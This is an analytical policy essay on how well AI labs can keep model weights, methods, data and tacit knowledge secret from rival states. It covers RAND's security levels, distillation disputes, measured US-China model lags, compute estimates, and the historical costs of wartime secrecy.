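*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research institute RAND, concentrated on weights partly because they combine all the chips, data and methods that go into a model. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, but RAND estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per 750 words or so. A thief therefore gets the result of that investment and needs only enough chips to run the model. RAND also thought weights were easier to protect than a model's architecture, its design before training, because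 an engineer can memorize an architecture.

Weights can leak through an intruder on the network, an employee with access, or a partner that has a copy. A lab has a fair chance of noticing if somebody is watching for large transfers, because a transfer of several terabytes stands out. Otherwise the lab may never find out, because the original file stays where it was and a government that runs the copy in secret has no reason to reveal it.

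### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined its security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attacker that each should stop. (They are not the same as Google DeepMind's levels 0 to 4, which Aschenbrenner cited.)

| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur's attempt | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker's opportunistic attempt | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
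| SL3 | An attack by a crime syndicate, or by an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million (an insider has less money but far more access) |
| SL4 | A standard operation by a leading state | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The step from SL3 to SL4 matters most for rivalry between states. RAND estimated that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 SL4-level operations a year, so a lab could face one even if it were not an intelligence service's top priority.

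The requirements rise steeply with each level. At SL2 a lab keeps its weights only on servers, never on laptops. At SL3 employees reach them only through software that makes copying difficult, and the lab runs a program to catch disloyal staff. At SL4 hardware limits how fast data can leave the servers. At SL5, except when the model is serving users, the weights are kept on a network with no outside connection. Nobody gets physical access to them unsupervised, and the lab builds its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers. An attacker would have to get through eight independent layers of security at SL5, compared with two at SL3.

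RAND described even SL5 only as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations. In 2024 it judged that no lab could reach SL5 yet, and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies. Sella Nevo, the study's lead author, told AI Frontiers in 2025 (*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*) that nobody had a reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that outsiders could not extract its secrets. A government could avoid this problem by keeping a military model offline, but companies that depend on selling access to their models have to connect them to the internet.

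The levels are based on interviews with about 30 experts rather than on tests. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is therefore a reasonable guess at what it would take to stop such an operation, and a lab that met every requirement could still have its weights stolen.

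Labs do not publish their security levels, so the evidence comes from outsiders. In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that labs sometimes still stored weights on researchers' laptops, which would fail SL2. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the leading labs at roughly SL3. If both are right, the labs have improved, but only to a level designed to stop criminals and disgruntled employees. A lab at SL3 should not expect to stop China's intelligence services. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also says that corporate security is unlikely to withstand a well-resourced state.

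### Why a sentence is harder to guard than a file

Two years after the weights study, another RAND team applied the same five-level scheme to algorithmic secrets in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The secrets it covers include methods for training a model, improving it after the main training run, and making the finished model run faster or better. They exist in code, design documents, chat messages, slides and people's heads.

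Secret training methods can be worth a great deal of compute. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, roughly a threefold gain each year. A lab that stole a year's worth of methods could therefore train as if it had about three times as many chips. Aschenbrenner claimed in *Situational Awareness* that American secrets could be worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times as much compute. At the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give, even a tenfold gain takes about 27 months. His figure could be right, but only if the thief took nearly everything a lab had learned in more than two years and had discovered none of it independently.

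The difficulty of guarding such methods is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a lab lets its weight servers send out no more than one megabyte per second. A one-terabyte file would need a million seconds to leave, or nearly 12 days, and the lab could use that time to notice the transfer and stop it. A sentence of 200 characters would leave in a fifth of a millisecond. It need not pass through the servers at all, because an employee can remember it. (Experts disagree about such limits even for weights. Some whom RAND interviewed thought them very useful and cheap, while others thought that they would fail and would get in the way of legitimate users.)

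Even the most valuable secrets can be small. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how much a method matters and how easy it is to defend. Their example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Participants in the team's workshop thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

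Some secrets are too large to pass on in a sentence. A complete training pipeline, for example, can run to tens of thousands of lines of code. But a short tip can still save a rival a lot of work. *Verifying Restrictions* cites practitioners who say that many ideas that do well in small experiments do poorly in large ones, and that testing them at scale takes a lot of compute. A rival may already have the winning idea on a list of fifty, in which case the valuable secret is which one works.

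The number of people who know a secret matters as much as its size. Aschenbrenner hoped that only dozens would need the implementation details, but he accepted that more people need the basic idea. If the basic idea is the valuable part, vetting a few dozen people won't protect it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing knowledge into compartments so that no single employee can give everything away. This is harder in AI than in many fields because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

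Protecting methods is also more intrusive than protecting weights. Nevo said that SL5 rules for weights would bind only small groups, since most work in a lab does not require reading the weights. To protect methods from the same attackers, the lab would have to control conversations, documents and travel. The strictest level in the 2026 study bans remote work on protected methods and includes on-site living quarters.

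The study drew on 20 experts, and most of its conclusions are judgments rather than measurements. The experts worried more about people than about hacking, especially employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference or over dinner. They also thought even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as exposed passwords and badly configured systems. A newer worry is that the lab's own AI tools, such as a coding assistant that can read the whole codebase, might reveal one team's secret to someone on another team who isn't supposed to see it.

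A lab may not notice that a method has leaked, because nothing goes missing and no large transfer shows up in the records. If a rival later releases a model that uses the same technique, the lab usually can't tell whether the rival stole the idea or found it independently. One precaution in the 2026 study is to plant false information, so that the lab can trace a leak if the false version turns up elsewhere. That works for documents, but it is not much use against an engineer who remembers the method correctly.

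### Training data and training environments

Labs once gathered most of their training data from the public internet. They now also pay for specialized material, including expert-written tasks and training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practices a job and receives a score. How a lab selects and cleans its data can be secret even when the text itself is public.

Much of this knowledge is outside the lab's control from the start. RAND pointed out in 2024 that labs often scrape their data from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers. A supplier that works for several labs also learns what each one requests, which is a clue to what each is trying to build.

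The supplier can then sell to someone else. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, alleges that American firms' training data is being sold to Chinese labs, which use it to build their models. He says policymakers have restricted exports of advanced chips but ignored data providers, and argues that existing law would let them stop the sales. This is a commentator's allegation, not a finding by a court or regulator. If he is right, much of the leakage is ordinary trade, which better security at the labs would not prevent.

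A sale is easier to trace than a theft because it usually leaves contracts and payment records that a government could demand to see. A stolen dataset is hard to recognize in the model that a rival trains on it. *Verifying Restrictions* concludes that keeping methods and training environments secret would delay a rival project at first, but would give no lasting assurance that the project had not advanced.

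### Tacit knowledge and the people who have it

The practical skill in a lab includes knowing how to keep a long training run from failing, which warning signs to ignore, and which promising ideas have already failed after months of work. No single person has all of it. According to *Verifying Restrictions*, the people who matter to frontier AI development plausibly number in the thousands or tens of thousands worldwide.

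People take such knowledge with them when they change jobs, usually legally. In the summer of 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, reportedly offering some of them pay packages of $100 million or more. California, where most of the leading American labs are based, does not enforce agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Employees may not take documents with them, but they still remember which experiments failed.

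China also recruits AI researchers, and Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told a commission of the US Congress that Beijing had used both rewards and pressure to bring them to the country. The rewards came through the Thousand Talents Program, which recruits scientists abroad, and the pressure through Operation Fox Hunt, a campaign to make Chinese citizens overseas return. By one count cited by AI Frontiers, nearly half of the world's top AI researchers are originally from China. A lab that refused to hire researchers from China would lose much of its talent, and one that wanted to vet them all to government standards might wait months or years for each clearance.

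Lohn also thinks that tacit knowledge is becoming easier to steal. His example is the machine that prints the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light. A thief with the blueprints would still struggle to build it and keep it running, because the necessary experience is in the minds of teams of engineers. But companies that want AI agents to do such work are now writing that experience down in files the agents can read, which an intruder could copy. The same should apply to AI labs, which use agents heavily in their own research, though it is unclear how much of their skill has moved into files.

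A lab can see who has left and often where they went, but it can seldom tell what they have passed on.

### The fact that something is possible

The Corson panel suspected in 1982 that the most important fact about a technology is that it exists. AI companies constantly reveal this fact because they have to tell customers and investors what their models can do.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, as an idea outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it hid the model's full reasoning from users. Four months later, the Chinese lab DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published an account of its training. OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek learned from o1's outputs. Whether or not it did, every other lab could see from o1 that the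 approach was worth the money.

A company can limit what outsiders learn by keeping a model off the market. In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, only to selected partners. Lohn noted that China could not try the model and would have to steal it to learn what it could do. But Anthropic had announced the model publicly, so rivals knew that an AI system could find such vulnerabilities. To hide that too, Anthropic would have had to tell no one about the model, including the software makers whose products it wanted to fix.

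### What labs are known to have lost

The clearest proven case is the theft by the Google engineer whom prosecutors charged in 2024. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The documents he took described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer, not model weights. According to the indictment, he copied files from May 2022 to May 2023. Google discovered the copying only that December, after learning that he had presented his own company to investors in Beijing.

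Model weights have also leaked from labs. By 2024 RAND knew of at least one leading model, and perhaps two, whose weights had got out irretrievably. In March 2023 somebody posted Meta's LLaMA model online soon after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the head of the French lab Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Both models got out through people whom the developers had trusted with them, so no break-in was needed. Both leaks came to light quickly because the files appeared in public.

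A third loss was the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which leaked at the end of March 2026. Lohn observed that Chinese readers would have found in it a routine that Anthropic used to sabotage models trained to copy its product. The leak exposed this defense, but not the weights of Anthropic's models.

The evidence for two intrusions comes from press reports. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and saw details of how its AI systems were designed, according to The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*. The New York Times made the breach public more than a year later. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in April 2026, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of Mythos Preview, an unauthorized group reached the model through access the company had given to a contractor. Being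 able to use a model gives an intruder much less than a copy of its weights would, because the company can cut off access but has no way to recover a stolen file.

None of these cases involves a foreign government copying the weights of a leading American model, but that is only weak reassurance, given how long the Google thefts went unnoticed. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Aschenbrenner quotes, assumed that China was downloading all the American labs' research every night, but he offered no evidence. American companies accuse Chinese labs of going to great lengths to copy their models through ordinary user access, which counts somewhat against his assumption, because the labs would have less reason to do so if they already had the weights and the recipes. This is not a strong argument, because a spy agency might have the weights and recipes and not share them with the labs.

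### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects a strong "teacher" model's answers to many questions and trains a "student" model to produce similar ones. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities without the developer seeing the teacher's weights. The developer also doesn't learn the methods that made the teacher good, and so may not know how to build the next generation of models.

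According to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026), every AI lab uses distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Labs distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, as DeepSeek did with R1. The dispute is about copying a competitor's model against that competitor's terms of use. Secrecy does little to prevent this, because the model's answers are what the lab sells. Fedasiuk thinks a ban on distillation would be unenforceable, since any customer who can read a model's answers can turn them into training data.

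The three leading American developers, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, have accused Chinese labs of copying their models by training on the outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In May Anthropic called the practice "systematic industrial espionage" and said Chinese labs also use American models as tools in their own AI research. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model while evading detection. Moonshot had just released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the leading American models.

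These accusations include numbers because distillation is the only kind of leak that passes entirely through the victim's own servers. Anthropic can count the questions and look for accounts that behave alike, but it has to infer who was behind the accounts and what they did with the answers. Outsiders cannot check the logs, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in making the accusations.

DeepSeek's researchers told the reviewers of their R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that R1's base model had trained on web pages, some of which contained text written by OpenAI's models. These statements are compatible, but they don't address Anthropic's later claims. On the other side, Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" on which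 the country's labs depend, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut that spares them from building their own data.

The alleged volumes of distillation are large enough to have helped Chinese labs progress. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models, so the 13 million exchanges attributed to MiniMax would be plenty for a serious effort, though the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek would be a modest supplement. But Fedasiuk argues that distillation accounts for less of the labs' progress than many in Washington would like to believe. He credits R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and he considers Moonshot's work on teams of cooperating agents homegrown. He expects that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress without halting it.

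That is probably about right. Even Anthropic gives distillation only part of the credit, and nobody has published a credible estimate of how much it contributes. Distillation also needs a better model to copy, so it can help a lab follow closely but is much less help in overtaking.

The law is also unsettled. Lohn told the commission that it was uncertain whether distilling a competitor's model violates American laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage. Fedasiuk proposes that the government punish the fraud, such as the fake accounts, but not distillation itself.

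### How long each kind could stay secret

The estimates below are rough judgments about leaks to a rival state with a first-class intelligence service. They leave out rediscovery, which can end a secret sooner.

| Kind of knowledge | How long a lab could probably keep it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge of a whole team | Years | Moderate |
| Weights, at SL5 and never connected to the internet | Years | Low |
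| Large training systems with many parts | Many months, perhaps more than a year | Low |
| Weights, at roughly SL3 | Months, if the rival makes theft a priority | Low |
| Specialized training data | Months, or no time at all if suppliers can sell it | Moderate |
| A method that fits in a sentence | Months | Moderate |
| The fact that something is possible | Until the company announces or releases it | High |

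Tacit knowledge is the hardest secret for a rival to get, because the rival has to hire or train a team and one defector brings only part of it. But if Aschenbrenner is right that Chinese engineers already know how to run large training jobs, it is also the secret that protects the United States least. Whether model weights can be kept secret is uncertain. No lab is known to have reached SL5, so its strength is untested, and at SL3 the outcome depends on how hard China tries, which outsiders cannot observe.

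Weights also go out of date. If a lab protects a model for a year, that may cover most of the model's useful life at the frontier, and anyone who steals it afterward gets an outdated model. A stolen method stays useful until something better replaces it. Methods are the hardest secrets to keep, and they may help a rival for longer than the weights, which labs work hardest to protect.

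## How long would it take rivals to catch up?

Secrecy can preserve a lead only until a rival discovers the same knowledge independently. Suppose a Chinese lab would work out an American method on its own in eight months. If a spy delivers the method after three months and the lab needs another two to put it to use, the American lead is five months. Perfect secrecy would have made it eight, so better security could add at most three months.

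Nobody can directly observe how long rivals would take to rediscover secret AI knowledge on their own. Researchers can measure how far Chinese models trail American ones, but Chinese labs reached that point with the help of published research, distillation and perhaps theft. The measured lag is therefore the lead that the United States keeps despite leaks. Perfect secrecy would lengthen that lead, but researchers can't tell from these measurements by how much.

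### How far behind Chinese models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the gap between open-weight and closed models on December 3, 2026. He used an index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, to find the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten each open-weight model's score. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese lab Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Because a Chinese model leads the open-weight group, the 93 days are also a rough estimate of the gap between China and the United States.

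The length of the gap depends on which release date is used. When Moonshot published the weights on November 4, the gap was 64 days, and it grew by a day every day after that. But Moonshot had been offering the model through its own app since October 24, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier 2026), and the gap on that date was 53 days. The October date is better for judging a rival state, because China had the model by then even though nobody could download it.

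Other measurements use different tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags on an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, look only at hacking ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in five fields.

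| Measurement | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | Five fields, with some private tests | 8 months |

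### Why the measurements differ

Much of the spread in estimates of the lag comes from whether developers can see the test beforehand. On benchmarks DeepSeek chose, V4 Pro matched American models that were about two months old. CAISI tested V4 Pro on a suite it had fixed before seeing any results and found that the model performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI used a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). The analysts find the values that best fit all the results, then check when an American model first matched the ability of V4 Pro, the Chinese model. On the reported scale, every 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then the best model in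 the test, scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times V4 Pro's.

V4 Pro scored 97% on a mathematics competition whose problems are public, compared with 92% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6. But on a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus scored 60%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, similarly estimated the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figures are probably closer to the truth, because developers can train models for a public test, either deliberately or by accidentally including its questions in the training data.

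Rivals lag further behind in hacking, the skill that worries governments most, than on most general measures. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to 12-month lead, and that this lead might have disappeared. A week later, the British and American institutes published a joint test of hacking ability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%.

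Some of the lag in hacking may be deliberate. According to Maier, Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and reduced it before releasing the weights. The company presumably knows how to leave the ability in, so tests of the downloadable model may understate what it could supply to the Chinese government.

The trend is also unclear. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag on one Artificial Analysis index peaked at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and had fallen to 2–3.5 months by mid-2026. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended a similar trend and projected that the gap would close on December 3, a date for which Raschka later calculated a lag of 93 days. Dborin did not believe the forecast, and when he repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks,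 the average lag stayed just under five months throughout. But AISI found that the lag in hacking had narrowed somewhat, from 6–10 months through most of 2025 to 4–7 months by July 2026.

### Models that nobody outside can use

Raschka counts only models that the public can use, and notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A contest between states calls for comparing the best model each side has, released or not, but his method leaves out models like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners.

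Chinese companies can hold models back too. If labs in both countries kept their models private for the same length of time, comparing their public models would still show roughly the right gap. This comparison probably understates the American lead, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much. American labs have restricted some of their most dangerous models, while a lab that is behind has good reason to release quickly and win customers.

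Mythos Preview is also the closest thing to a test of how fast a rival can match an ability without access to the original model. Chinese labs could not buy access to it, so they could not distill it directly, and nobody has reported that they stole its weights. In September the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), found that it too was strong at building complete exploits without human help. The paper concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after Mythos Preview was announced.

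Five months is therefore a useful but imperfect estimate of how long rediscovery takes. Zhipu knew from the announcement that such a model was possible. By June, Anthropic was also selling Fable 5, a later model that Chinese labs could have tried to distill. If Anthropic had said nothing about Mythos Preview, rivals might have taken longer to catch up with the United States.

### One result from two labs

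In October 2026, AI models at two American companies separately overturned a famous assumption in computer science, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a logic problem called 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false values to those variables satisfies a list of conditions. OpenAI released its refutation on October 26, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic then posted its own, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

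Anthropic's model could not have copied OpenAI's paper, which came out ten days later. The gap between the discoveries may not have been ten days, since OpenAI's model must have found its proof some time before the company released it. But even if each company had kept its result completely secret, the other would still have had it, probably within weeks. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow recounts that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Their work was much easier because they knew from publication that the hypothesis was false and how one proof went.

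A Chinese lab might not have found the proof within weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic are very similar competitors. Both are based in San Francisco, recruit from the same pool of researchers and can buy similar chips. Both also used internal models, and no Chinese lab is known to have had anything as strong at the time.

The problem was also unusually well suited to rediscovery, because everyone in the field knew the question and a computer can check a proof. An improvement in how a lab trains its models is harder to rediscover, because a researcher may not know which question to ask and has to test each candidate answer in expensive experiments. People also notice when two labs make the same discovery, but they don't notice an unpublished method that only one lab has found.

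The episode does suggest how secrets may be lost when AI systems make the discoveries. If a model finds a result mainly because it has become capable enough, a rival's model may find the same result when it reaches that level. The lead on the discovery would then last about as long as the lead in models. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems, and the lead would end when the first of them reached that level.

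### When knowledge is not enough

Others argue that rivals mostly lack something other than knowledge. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), by the political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, makes this argument about weapons by comparing two attempts to imitate a leader. Before the First World War, Germany soon built its own versions of the Dreadnought, Britain's revolutionary battleship. A century later, China struggled for many years to match the American F-22 stealth fighter, even with the benefits of globalization and cyber espionage.

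Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has so many interdependent parts that a small flaw in one can ruin the whole aircraft. Engineers learn to find and fix such flaws through experience, which makes much of their skill tacit. A country that steals the plans of a stealth fighter still needs the laboratories, suppliers and specialists to use them, and building those can take nearly as long as developing the aircraft from scratch. German shipyards, by contrast, could adapt skills and machinery they already had.

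How quickly a rival could catch up by stealing AI knowledge depends on what it steals. A competent team with enough suitable chips could probably get stolen model weights running within days or weeks. A stolen training method would probably take months to use, because the thief would have to fit it into a different system and then train a new model.

China also already has the skills that the imitator in the Gillis' argument lacks. By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind. In that time DeepSeek had to recognize the value of reasoning models, get the method to work and train one, though it may have started before OpenAI's release, in which case the work could have taken longer. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes R1 as a quick pivot to a new idea, and K3 as the result of steady work on data, algorithms and scale. Labs that can do both would not need years to absorb a stolen method.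 The Gillis' argument is stronger for chips and the machines that make them, where China's difficulties closely resemble its difficulties with the F-22.

### Compute and the 12 to 24 month claim

The United States has its clearest advantage in compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027.

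In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that China has enough talent and that a lack of compute holds its labs back. Some observers think a chip shortage forces those labs to invent more efficient methods. Anthropic replied that finding such methods also takes compute, since a lab with more chips can run more experiments. It expects this advantage to grow as AI systems do more of the research. Anthropic wrote that if the United States closed the loopholes in its chip controls and stopped distillation, "it may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead". In its scenario, China would not match a 2028 American model until 2029 or 2030.

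A rough calculation suggests that this is plausible. Suppose a country's AI ability depends on its compute multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. New computing capacity grows about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart and colleagues, and methods have improved about threefold a year, so the leader's ability grows about 7.5-fold a year. Anthropic cites a study that expects the United States to have about 11 times China's compute if it tightens its chip controls. With equally good methods, China would be ln 11/ln 7.5 = 1.2 years behind, or about 14 months. If its methods were also a year out of date, the American advantage would be 33-fold and the lag about 21 months. Both results fall within Anthropic's range, and the difference between them suggests that guarding methods could add about seven months to the lag from chip controls.

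The same formula overestimates China's current lag. At a compute ratio of about seven to one, it puts China a year behind even if Chinese methods are just as good, but the measured lags run from three to eight months. One explanation is that Chinese labs use more American technology than the totals suggest. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, points to trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Anthropic cites reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, and it also blames distillation. If this is the whole explanation, closing those routes could produce a lead of a year or more.

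The other explanation is that total compute matters less than the formula assumes. American companies divide their chips among several competing labs and hundreds of millions of users, while a Chinese lab needs only enough for one good training run. Chinese labs also develop some methods of their own. If this explanation is right, tighter controls would lengthen the lead by less than Anthropic hopes. The evidence doesn't yet distinguish between the two explanations, and both are probably partly true.

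Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policies it recommends, because they would make the models of its competitors Moonshot and Zhipu worse. It does cite executives at Chinese labs who also name compute as their main constraint. Their statements are better evidence than Anthropic's own opinion, though companies that want to buy American chips also have reasons to emphasize the shortage.

Events since May have not matched Anthropic's forecast of a 12-to-24-month gap. In July, Interconnects judged that K3 had cut the gap from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five. Anthropic could fairly answer that this fits its pessimistic scenario, in which the government does too little and Chinese models are only a few months behind. The 12-to-24-month forecast is conditional, and nobody has yet met the conditions for long enough to test it.

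### A range for the lead

A reasonable estimate of the American lead over China at the end of 2026 is four to ten months. The low end is Raschka's three months plus one, because public tests make the follower look closer than it is and his method leaves out unreleased American models. The high end is CAISI's eight months plus two for the same unreleased models. The added months are guesses, but the five-month gap between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview falls within the range.

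Stronger secrecy alone might lengthen the lead to about a year, if theft and distillation explain a large part of China's progress. A two-year lead would also require China to lose much of its access to American chips and Chinese chipmakers to stay far behind. Smuggling, a breakthrough at Huawei, or a long pause by American labs that China did not match would narrow the lead. A new idea that depends little on compute could also narrow it quickly.

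Automated research would widen the lead if the best models speed up work on their successors and only the leader has enough chips to run many copies of them. But it would narrow the lead if a rival's slightly older models can rediscover the same methods with little compute.

Faster progress would also make each month of the lead matter more. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead means they can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as open models can. If the doubling time fell to two months, the same lead would mean tasks 4.6 times as long.

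## What does secrecy cost the state that imposes it?

A government could make its AI secrets safer by moving every researcher to a guarded compound and forbidding them to publish, travel or sell anything, but this would probably make its AI program worse. Secrecy is practical only if its benefits to the state outweigh its drawbacks, which include much more than the expense of guards and vaults.

| Cost | Evidence |
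|---|---|
| Slower research, because people can't share results | Measurements from wartime patents, arguments about AI |
| Lost sales | Measurements from one chemical company, arguments about AI |
| Security staff and buildings | An estimate for university research |
| Loss of foreign-born staff | Individual cases, and insiders' guesses about AI labs |
| Less outside checking of safety and other claims | Arguments |
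| Limits on publication, speech and privacy | Rules and case counts on record, arguments about the harm |

### What happened when inventions became secret

During the Second World War, the US patent office ordered more than 11,000 patent applications, about one in 25, to be kept secret. An inventor who received such an order could not get a patent or tell anyone about the invention, and had no right of appeal. Breaking the order could bring a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. The office lifted nearly all the orders on November 30, 1945. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) uses that date to compare inventions that had been secret for years with similar ones secret for only months.

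Firms were more likely to stop patenting in a field when secrecy orders had covered a large share of their wartime patent applications in it. The effect lasted until at least 1960 and was strongest among small firms and firms without government research contracts.

Secrecy also held back other inventors. Among firms without such contracts, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to receive later citations than secret patents from 1940, which had stayed hidden much longer. Gross compared each group with ordinary patents from the same year and field. The gap appeared in inventions filed three or four years later and then faded, so secrecy probably delayed a generation of follow-on work but did not suppress the ideas permanently.

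To look for lost sales, Gross searched the catalogs of DuPont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for new chemical terms from wartime patents. About 10% of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in the catalogs. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in the 1944 and 1946 editions, but by 1949 the two groups did not differ significantly.

The orders did keep technology hidden. In *The manifold impacts of compulsory invention secrecy*, Gross finds that words from secret patents, such as "radar", "fission" and "penicillin", became much more common in print as soon as the orders ended. The total damage is harder to measure, because patent records can't show whether firms invented less or only filed fewer patents, and because the fields with the most secrecy orders grew quickly both before and after the war.

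Firms with government contracts had no detectable loss of citations, perhaps because they could get permission to share secret inventions with military suppliers. If AI followed the same pattern, a lab inside a national project might lose little, while universities and startups outside it would lose access to ideas they could have built on.

### Buildings, barriers and people

Security also costs money directly. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, estimated that access controls could add $1 million to $3 million a year to a university program with a research budget of about the same size, roughly doubling its cost (cited in Donovan 2026, *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem*). The estimate draws on what the University of Oklahoma spent on secure buildings and compliance staff. Much of that spending is fixed, so it would hardly matter to a company with billions to spend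 on data centers, but it could shut a small university laboratory out of controlled research.

Barriers between teams can let mistakes go uncorrected. Donovan, who used to work on research security at the White House, retells the physicist Richard Feynman's story about Oak Ridge, where the Manhattan Project separated uranium for the bomb. The staff there did not know enough nuclear physics to solve their production problems, because the people who understood it worked at Los Alamos. Their ignorance also put the plant at risk of a major accident. Feynman and others persuaded the government to share the physics, and production recovered.

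Security measures can also drive knowledge abroad. In the 1950s the United States detained and deported Qian Xuesen, a co-founder of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, because officials feared that he supported the Chinese Communists. He went on to build China's missile and space programs. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a single mistake can do serious harm.

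Donovan adds that when American scientists stop working with Chinese ones, they also stop learning what Chinese laboratories are doing. Spies are a poor substitute because few intelligence officers know enough science to pass as researchers.

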